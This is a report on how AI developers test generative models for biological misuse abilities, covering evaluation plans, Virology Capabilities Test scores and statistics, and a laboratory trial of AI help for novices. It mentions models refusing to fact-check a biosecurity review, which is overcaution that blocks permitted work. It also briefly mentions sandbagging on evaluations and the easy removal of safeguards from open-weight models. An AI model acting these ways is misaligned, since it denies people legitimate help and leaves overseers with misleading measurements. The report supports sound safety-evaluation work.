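# Internal Evaluation Plans for Detecting Biological Misuse Capabilities in Generative AI

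## What an internal evaluation plan for biological misuse contains

Generative AI models answer questions about biology, help scientists troubleshoot failed experiments, and increasingly operate scientific software on their own. Nearly all of this serves medicine and research, but some of it could also help someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models therefore test new ones for such abilities, usually before release. An internal evaluation plan is a developer's written commitment about which tests it runs, who runs and judges them, when they happen, and how it will respond to the results. Several large developers publish the outline of their plan in a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

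The developer has to test first because it controls access to the model until release. Before then, outside evaluators such as SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, can test only the versions a company agrees to share. The developer also decides whether to add filters, limit access to vetted users or hold the model back, and these measures take time to prepare. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, the test before release is close to the last chance to act. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a company cannot recall such a model, monitor its use or update its filters. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from the open-weight models it studied.

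### Why biology is hard to test

Biological knowledge is dual-use because the same facts and techniques serve both vaccine research and weapons work. A developer therefore cannot count every expert-level answer as a failure or every refusal as a success. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes how Turner asked AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject matter, so he proofread the review by hand.

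Evaluators may not let people build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they use proxies, which are harmless tasks that call on similar skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives legal and safety reasons for this approach. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, summarises a recent example from OpenAI's system card (its published report on tests and safeguards), in which an outside firm asked GPT-6.2 to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three benign stand-in organisms. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of capabilities and governance, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict what happens at a laboratory bench.

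Outsiders often have to take the content of a biological misuse test on trust, whereas in most sciences a doubtful reader can look at the test material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that publishing the details may draw attention to the very misuse that evaluators want to prevent. It therefore matters a good deal who wrote the test and who judged the answers.

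### Novices, experts and the obstacles between an idea and a weapon

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two ways AI could add to the danger of biological weapons. Language models can gather scattered knowledge, explain it to beginners and mention things they did not know to ask about, so they may bring unskilled people closer to doing what experts already can. Biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences, could extend what experts can do and so increase the maximum harm anyone could cause.

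These dangers call for different tests, because a model that teaches a virologist nothing may still help a student a great deal, and a state laboratory may benefit from a design tool that no student could operate. For the novice danger, an evaluator checks whether untrained people with the model outperform untrained people with a search engine. That comparison is nearly useless for the expert danger, where the evaluator needs to measure the model against specialists on problems they find hard.

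The line between language models and biological tools is becoming less clear. Using biological tools generally requires expertise, but RAND researchers warn that agents built on language models may lower this barrier by running the tools for non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that the combination may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone. A plan that covers only the bare language model would miss those capabilities.

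Even a very helpful answer from a model leaves most of the work undone. Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. Planning depends largely on knowledge, but even a well-informed person has to get past suppliers, controls and screening to acquire materials. Laboratory skill comes partly from practice, and production needs equipment, time and often several people who can keep a secret. Help with one obstacle may not remove the next. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a competent attack plan does not supply the equipment, time or tacit knowledge to carry it out.

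Tacit knowledge is know-how that people seldom write down, and AI can help with some kinds more than others. Sandbrink expects muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, to stay largely out of reach of an AI assistant. But an expert could put unwritten adjustments to a protocol into words, and a model might learn to do so too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce biological weapons even though its lead scientist was a PhD virologist with access to relevant protocols. Sandbrink thinks tailored troubleshooting help might have helped the virologist overcome at least one of his failures.

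The length of the chain is only partly reassuring. Pannu and colleagues note that remote-controlled laboratories and robots are already lowering some of the practical barriers. A developer needs an explicit account of which obstacle currently stops which kind of person, and a test aimed at that obstacle.

### Capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies

Biological tests measure different things, but developers and journalists often report them all under one heading. In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, described a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that is trying to correct this. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation by what they measure.

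A **capability evaluation** measures performance on specified tasks to estimate what a model, or a configured system (the model with its tools, instructions and settings), can do. A high score is evidence that the ability exists, but not that a malicious person could use it to cause harm, which also depends on other obstacles they would face. Evaluators can use scores to compare an old model with a new one only if they tested both in comparable ways and the tasks are still hard enough to tell the models apart.

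A **safeguard evaluation** tests whether refusals, filters, access rules or monitoring prevent harmful help. The result applies to the configuration the evaluators tested and does not measure the model's underlying capability. A model that refuses every dangerous question may still be able to answer all of them, and anyone who later removes the safeguards gets access to whatever the model can do.

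An **uplift study** compares what people achieve with AI and without it. This comes closest to measuring whether AI would help an attacker, but the result may not hold for other people, tasks or levels of access. Pannu and colleagues discuss two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024 that found no statistically significant improvement in planning when people playing attackers used a language model rather than a search engine. In one of them, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but the differences could have been due to chance. When a small trial finds no significant effect, there may be no effect, or the trial may have had too few participants to detect one. Pannu and colleagues rightly decline to treat the studies as definitive.

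None of the three directly measures biological risk. NTI says that to infer risk from a score, an evaluator needs a threat model (an account of who might attack, in what setting and by what route) and evidence that the measured ability weakens a real bottleneck or makes the harm worse. A higher score on a knowledge quiz may mean little if attackers are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, in which case evidence that a system can troubleshoot a failed experiment may be more useful.

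The kinds of evaluation describe what an evaluator is trying to learn. The method is a separate choice, and the industry's usual vocabulary for it comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* of December 2024:

- **Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They are cheap to repeat, and they can serve a capability evaluation (how many answers are right?) or a safeguard evaluation (how many harmful requests does the model refuse?).
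- **Red-teaming** is open-ended probing by experts who try to draw harmful help from a model, often by acting out a form of misuse.
- **Controlled trials** divide people into groups with and without the model, and are the normal design for an uplift study.

The taxonomy also sorts tests by subject: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge tied to a particular stage of weapon-making, and the ability to carry out steps automatically.

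Each method can mislead in a different way. Benchmark scores are inflated when the training data included the questions or similar ones. Red-teaming tends to stop once the model produces harmful text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely including a baseline of what the same people could have found with an ordinary web search. Controlled trials are arguably the most realistic method, but the organisers supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to come up with alone. The trials are also expensive and slow, and ethics limits what they can include, which is why *BioTIER* (2026), a paper introducing a refusal benchmark, concludes that they cannot replace tests of the model itself.

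### When a low score means something

A high score on a sound test is fairly easy to interpret. Most difficulties arise with low scores, because a developer that wants to release a model needs to show that the model lacks a capability. According to NTI, a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluators made an adequate effort to elicit it.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability, through better instructions, tools, computing time or further training. A low score, such as 30 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, is reassuring only if it reflects a lack of skill. The questions may instead measure something else, the model may have refused half of them, or the evaluators may have allowed it too little computation to reason properly. The Frontier Model Forum also lists deliberate underperformance,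 known as sandbagging, though in 2025 it did not consider this a significant risk when models act unprompted. NTI mentions that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that evaluators do not always report the setting.

Refusals are the easiest of these confusions to avoid. Developers do so by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-refusal". They do this because determined people can often get around refusals, so the developer should know what the model can do without them. SecureBio asks companies for versions without safety filters or safety training, also tests near-final versions with the safeguards on, and states publicly when it thinks its access was insufficient.

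The Forum recommends that elicitation match what a realistic adversary could do with the money and techniques available, plus a margin because users keep finding better techniques after release. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to developers' judgement, which outsiders can seldom check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports against a reporting standard called STREAM and found all of them weak on detailing elicitation conditions.

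Even with better practice, tests may be unable to rule out a harmful capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as generally insufficient for this. In a warning quoted by Zhang, Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A plan therefore has to state what the developer will do when the evidence is inconclusive, because otherwise the people under pressure to launch will probably decide.

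### Responsibilities, methods and dates

A usable plan has three parts, and the first is a list of **responsibilities**. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep the team that assesses models separate from the team that builds them. Some also separate the assessors from the executives who decide on release, so that technical staff can report bad news without having to worry about the launch schedule. The decision-maker needs the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the risk that remains. Otherwise responsibility is spread across so many teams that no one is accountable. Some developers also write down their method and scoring rules before they begin, which makes it harder to change the criteria later to suit the results. The Forum cautions that flaws in a test often surface only when people run it, so developers should still write the criteria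 down first but openly record any changes they make.

The plan must also match **methods to capabilities**. The Forum describes three levels of assessment, each more expensive than the last. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer already considers safe. If that is inconclusive, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help with a specific step that experts believe holds attackers back, for example by guiding a novice through laboratory work. If the model can help with every bottleneck the experts identify, a threat simulation has people attempt a long sequence of proxy steps with and without it. Developers publish partial versions of this matching. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) pairs named tests with two domains, knowledge and experimental design, and states that they do not cover every ability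 that might help in practice. Pannu and colleagues would add thresholds that the developer sets in advance and ties to particular actions. They would also build the tests around capabilities rather than lists of known pathogens, since a list cannot anticipate something new.

Finally, the plan sets **dates** for testing. Developers run many biological tests after the main training and before adding safeguards, when the model's underlying ability is easiest to see. That can be late for a model much stronger than its predecessor, so some developers also run light benchmarks during training as an early warning. The Forum estimates that a relative assessment takes days and that a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings look worrying. If the launch schedule leaves no time for these assessments, the developer has effectively decided the result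 in advance. Testing should also continue after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so a refusal score from launch day becomes outdated.

### Voluntary and binding plans

Most existing commitments of this kind are voluntary. Zhang describes them as nested if-then promises, in which a company agrees to apply a particular safeguard if a model crosses a threshold. He adds that their effectiveness is largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would keep them under pressure. The company that made the promise also interprets it and can usually rewrite it.

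A plan is binding when someone other than the developer can enforce it, through law, a contract or a regulator's powers. The European Union and several American states have begun to legislate, but according to Zhang, public rules have so far mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular tests. A plan must also be specific to be enforced effectively. A regulator can check whether a named officer signed off a specified test, on a version of the model without refusals, by a fixed date, but it can do little with a promise of "appropriate testing before deployment".

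## How the Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge and troubleshooting

Question benchmarks are the cheapest biological tests a developer can run, and the most common. Epoch AI's review of developers' system cards, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), found that benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), an account of SecureBio's AI work, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or safety frameworks.

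### What the questions ask

The original test has 322 questions about practical virology. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The topics include isolating viruses, modifying them genetically and growing cells in culture. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology. It also left out overtly hazardous material, so a perfect score would not show that a model knows how to make a weapon.

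Each question had to test knowledge that was important for competent laboratory work and hard to find through a web search, and other experts had to approve it, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test. The search condition is important for misuse because a model adds little if it only repeats what an attacker could have looked up.

The questions are designed to work in several formats, but SecureBio recommends multiple-response. In this format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. For example, a question might show a dish of cells that failed to grow properly and list seven possible explanations, three of them correct. There is no partial credit, so someone who picks only two of the three correct explanations scores zero.

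Guessing rarely works in this format. Four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false, so a random guess succeeds about 6 per cent of the time, and with ten statements the chance falls to about one in a thousand. Epoch AI reports that the multiple-response version was harder for models than the open questions, even though it lists possible answers.

### Why experts average 22 per cent

SecureBio asked about three dozen expert virologists to take portions of the test, and gave them questions from their own sub-fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in such baselines had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource, including the internet, except language models and colleagues. The virologists' average score was 22.1 per cent.

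The scoring rule explains much of why specialists score so low on questions in their own area. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8 to the power of seven, or 21 per cent. If the accuracy on each statement rises to 92 per cent, the chance of a full match rises to 56 per cent, which is also the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and mistakes probably cluster, but it shows how all-or-nothing marking can turn a moderate gap in knowledge into a large gap in scores.

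The average score is also lower because the questions were selected to be hard to answer with a search engine. The test did not allow virologists to ask a colleague or run another experiment, as they could at work. The 22 per cent is therefore a fair measure of one specialist working alone for up to half an hour, but it probably understates what a laboratory could do.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

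When SecureBio and its partners published the test in 2025, the leading reasoning model outscored 94 per cent of the roughly three dozen experts, even on questions in their own sub-fields. Anthropic published later scores for Mythos 5 and its predecessors in a 2026 system card, and its card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives some of them to three decimal places. The score for Opus 4.6 comes from *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The newest scores are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other open models.

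| Model | Score (%) | Questions | Likely range (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 | 322 | 43–53 | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3 | 322 (assumed) | 43–54 | *RSP Evaluations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4 | 322 (assumed) | 52–63 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 322 (assumed) | 45–55 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 322 (assumed) | 42–52 | Anthropic |
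| Claude Mythos 5 | 56 | 322 (assumed) | 51–61 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0 | 322 | 47–57 | SecureBio |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4 | 107, text only | 47–66 | Reflection AI |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5 | 107, text only | 46–65 | Reflection AI |
| Beam | 52 | 107, text only | 43–61 | Reflection AI |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 107, text only | 41–60 | Reflection AI |

We calculated the likely ranges from the score and the number of questions, as explained below. For Anthropic's models, we assume the original set of 322 questions, because Anthropic compares its results with that set's expert average of 0.221.

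Reflection AI used a different version, VCT-V2, which SecureBio released in July 2026. It has 279 questions, but 172 need an image, so Reflection AI used only the other 107. Experts averaged 21.1 per cent on that subset, close to the original figure, but the two sets may still differ in difficulty for models. GLM-5.2's 56.4 per cent and Mythos 5's 56 per cent come from different tests, so they are not evidence that an open-weight model has caught up with Anthropic's.

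Scores can also differ depending on who ran the test. SecureBio described GPT-5.5's 52 per cent as the highest score of any model it had tested, although Anthropic reported 57.4 per cent for Mythos Preview. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 Hindustan Times article, gives a range of 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models without naming them. The settings, the amount of reasoning and the model version may all have varied.

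### How much of a difference is chance

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3, over at least ten runs of the test. The margin measures how much the average varies when the same model repeats the same 322 questions. Those questions are only a sample of the virology troubleshooting a developer wants to assess, and another 322 of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The margin does not include this uncertainty, and more runs would not reduce it.

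The usual estimate of this sampling error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 50 per cent on 322 questions, the error is 2.8 percentage points. Roughly doubling it gives a 95 per cent range of about 5.5 points either way. On 107 questions, the range is about 9.5 points either way. Averaging over several runs narrows these ranges a little, but the number of questions has a much larger effect.

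A comparison between two models has more error than either score alone. If the errors were independent, two models near 50 per cent would have to differ by nearly 8 points on the full test for chance to be an unlikely explanation. But a smaller gap can be enough because both models answer the same questions, and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the models disagree on a fifth of the questions, a gap of about 5 points is enough. An outsider who has only the total scores cannot tell which figure applies.

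By this measure, the difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is not meaningful, since it is only four or five questions. The four Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8, score within 3 points of each other and are also indistinguishable. Both Mythos models beat Opus 4.8 by at least 9 points, which is probably a real difference. They lead Opus 4.7 by 6 to 7 points, and Anthropic would have to compare the answers question by question to determine whether that difference is real.

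The rankings of the open models are even less certain. Beam tied for third place among the thirteen that Reflection AI tested, but GLM-5.2's lead of 4.4 points over it is only about five questions. Even if the two models disagreed on only a fifth of the questions, the gap would need to be around 8 or 9 points to be statistically significant. With 107 questions, the test can show that all of these models score well above the experts, but little more.

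### When every model beats the experts

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer help to tell models apart, usually because they approach 100 per cent. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that two of the three most widely used biological benchmarks were largely saturated and that VCT was not. The top score on the full VCT is about 57 per cent, so scores can still rise, though some of the questions that the top model missed may be ones on which experts would disagree.

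Anthropic calls a VCT result notable if it meets or exceeds the expert average of 0.221, and every model in the table scores more than twice that. Because every new model passes this threshold so easily, it cannot show whether the latest one is more dangerous than the last. Expert percentiles have the same problem. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before it, so no later model can reach a higher percentile.

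SecureBio has written further question sets that cover other parts of biology:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions on work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse.
- World Class Biology has 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge. The answers are free-form, and graders mark them against a list of required points and errors.

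These tests fill gaps in VCT, but their expert baselines are no more useful than VCT's. All thirteen models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert baseline of 31 per cent on the pathogen test, and the top five scored within one point of one another. On World Class Biology, experts averaged below 14 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent.

A developer could set a harder human standard, such as the score of a team of top virologists. The Hindustan Times article puts scores of 55 to 61 per cent on a par with such teams, so this standard would at least be close enough to current models' scores to tell the models apart. But it would stop doing so once models improved again. The Frontier Model Forum's relative assessment, which compares a new model with an earlier one, would stay useful for longer.

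### Scores that are too high or too low

A model's scores are too high when its training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with human participants, a few of whom found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Programs that gather training data can find such questions too.

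Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that models will train on them, and SecureBio does not publish its newer tests. However, it licenses evaluations to several developers, and each has to keep the questions out of its own training data. Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions after training ends and having experts confirm that they are about as hard as the old ones. If the model does much worse on the new set, it has probably memorised some of the old one. Virology knowledge a model learned from papers and textbooks does not count as contamination, because the model can use it to help someone.

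Refusals make scores too low, because exact-match marking counts them as wrong answers. When SecureBio ran the pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent. Excluding the refused questions only partly solves this, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the ones the model refused. GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions, so its VCT score is easier to interpret.

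Formatting can also cause marking errors. Reflection AI's test software gave models an answer template with a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some models copied the sign into their answers. Reflection AI removed the signs before marking because the software would otherwise have counted these answers as missing.

### What other question sets measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including biology and chemistry. It was built largely to help researchers make models "unlearn" that knowledge. Epoch AI thinks many of the questions resemble a science quiz, so a high score shows that a model has broad knowledge but is weak evidence that it could troubleshoot a failed experiment.

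LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful assistant in ordinary biology. Its parts cover reading figures, working with biological sequences and planning the cloning of DNA. ProtocolQA is the part most like VCT because it involves troubleshooting. It asks the model to find errors that FutureHouse inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI objects that invented errors may not resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and that an attacker could just read the correct protocol.

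OpenAI has its own set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Its name suggests a similar aim to VCT's, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions. Epoch AI considers VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, mainly because it targets practical knowledge that published sources tend to leave out. That seems right, though this judgement only compares the three tests and leaves open how closely VCT tracks real-world capability.

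### From a high score to real danger

Virology experiments often fail, and a person who cannot work out why is stuck, even with a good written protocol. Until recently, that person usually needed help from an experienced colleague. The argument for taking high scores seriously is that a model that beats nearly all specialists on troubleshooting questions might offer similar help to people who have no such colleague. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, conclude that more people can now get the rare knowledge needed to attempt misuse. Mueller and Donoughe, however, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

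Critics reply that written answers do not measure hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial in a physical laboratory, also raises the possibility that strong results on knowledge tests overestimate a model's effect on laboratory work. Epoch AI accepts much of this objection but thinks it can be overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill clearly above the other obstacles.

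A novice also gets less out of a model than the model's own test score suggests. A test question describes the experiment clearly, but a beginner may not know which details to mention. The Hindustan Times article reports that novices using language models scored 28 per cent on VCT, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Even Mythos Preview got more than four in ten VCT questions at least partly wrong, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, says that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

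Epoch AI concludes that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This is persuasive, but it makes VCT less useful for the strongest models than it was in 2025, because none of them scores poorly any more. Developers respond to similar results in different ways, and a VCT score alone is not enough to judge which response is right. Anthropic treats its VCT scores as one indicator among several that support strict safeguards. Reflection AI published Beam's weights after assessing its effect on biological weapons risk as limited, although Beam scored 52 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for the experts.

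### Screening and triggers

VCT can still help clear small or specialised models. If such a model scores below the experts even with its refusals removed and after a serious effort to elicit its capabilities, the developer has some reason to think it would give poor guidance on virology. For larger models, the test's main advantage is speed. In about a week of access to the GPT-5.5 versions, SecureBio ran VCT at least ten times alongside its other evaluations. A developer with permanent access could run it at intervals during training and after every significant change to the model.

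Frequent testing is most useful if a plan specifies in advance which results call for more expensive tests. Each new model should be compared with the last one that had the full set of tests. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.8. The model did not outperform Mythos Preview on the biological evaluations that Anthropic considered most informative, so Anthropic ran only automated tests and skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Opus 4.8 scored 47.0 per cent on VCT and Mythos Preview scored 57.4, a gap large enough to support that decision.

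An outside auditor can check such a rule only if the plan fixes the test version, the answer format, the number of runs and the model's reasoning setting. The plan should also state how large a rise in score leads to the next test, and require the developer to keep the answers to each question so that the auditor can compare two models properly.

A clear rise on VCT is a good reason to run deeper tests, but those tests are still worth running when the score is flat. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview, so evaluators relying on VCT alone would have missed the significant gains in capability that Anthropic found through its wider set of biological and chemical evaluations, which included work with human experts.

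## What a laboratory trial found about AI help for novices

High scores on virology questions don't show whether a beginner with a model could do anything useful at a laboratory bench. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this with 153 participants between June and August 2025, in the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

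### Who took part and what they did

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area through universities, social media and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most (81 per cent) were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects, so "novice" here usually means a science student with very little laboratory experience. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

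An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus AI. The internet-only group had search engines, scientific papers, YouTube and read-only access to forums, and firewalls blocked its access to AI tools. The AI group could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in.

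Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training but no teaching and no protocols. For each task they got only a goal, and they had to find a method, work out the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site kept them harmless by using unrelated, low-risk materials in each task. Three tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing an adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot replicate on its own. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

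Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its primary endpoint, or main outcome, as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the makers of the tested models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the registration and blind assessment also limited any influence it could have had.

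### Nine people finished the core sequence

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the internet arm's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

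The single tasks look better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and AI (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10 | 7 |

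None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), with people using AI succeeding about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). That result is weaker than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out, comes from a one-sided test (testing only for a benefit from AI) and is not adjusted for testing several tasks.

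Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few reached the end.

### Where the 1.4-fold estimate comes from

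The same paper also estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculated this figure after the trial because the primary comparison depended on only nine completions. The later analysis uses every participant's success or failure on all five tasks, 765 outcomes in total, and adjusts for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. It also treats AI's effects on the five tasks as related, so the results for one task influence the estimates for the others.

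The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a probability for each possible size of effect. For a new task of the same general kind, the central estimate of the ratio is 1.42, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 if the model's assumptions hold. The probability that AI helped at all is about 86 per cent, which leaves roughly a one in seven chance that it made no difference or hindered the novices.

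The primary test checks whether the data rule out "no effect", and nine completions are too few to rule out much. The Bayesian analysis estimates how large the effect probably was, which it can do even when the uncertainty is wide. The two figures also describe different achievements. For the whole core sequence, the Bayesian estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. That is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because the AI arm did better on most of the individual tasks.

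The primary analysis is the fairer test because the team committed to it before seeing any data. The Bayesian figure is probably the better estimate of the effect's size, and several versions of the Bayesian model gave similar pooled estimates. Both results are consistent with a modest benefit.

### What the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

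n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The formula divides by the square of their difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per arm, compared with about 77 in the trial.

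| Success without AI (%) | Success with AI (%) | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 9.2 (1.4 times) | about 1,600 |
| 6.6 | 13.2 (double) | about 320 |
| 6.6 | 19.8 (triple) | about 100 |
| 18.8 | 40.4 (the team's planning assumption) | about 70 |

With 77 people per arm, the chance of detecting a doubling by this standard was only about 28 per cent. Hong and colleagues used a more lenient one-sided test and estimated a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Five people in the internet arm finished, so the AI arm would have needed 13 completions for a significant result under their test. Ten completions, twice as many as in the internet arm, would not have been enough.

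The last row of the table shows how this happened. The team expected nearly a fifth of the internet arm and a much larger share of the AI arm to finish, and the trial was big enough for those rates. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately also overestimated completion, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus was much harder for beginners than the pilot tests had suggested.

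The trial would almost certainly have detected a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 33 per cent. It is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in eight weeks. But it cannot distinguish a doubling from no effect, and a doubling could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to release a model.

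### Novices did much better on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit with models from the same period. Their participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with or without AI.

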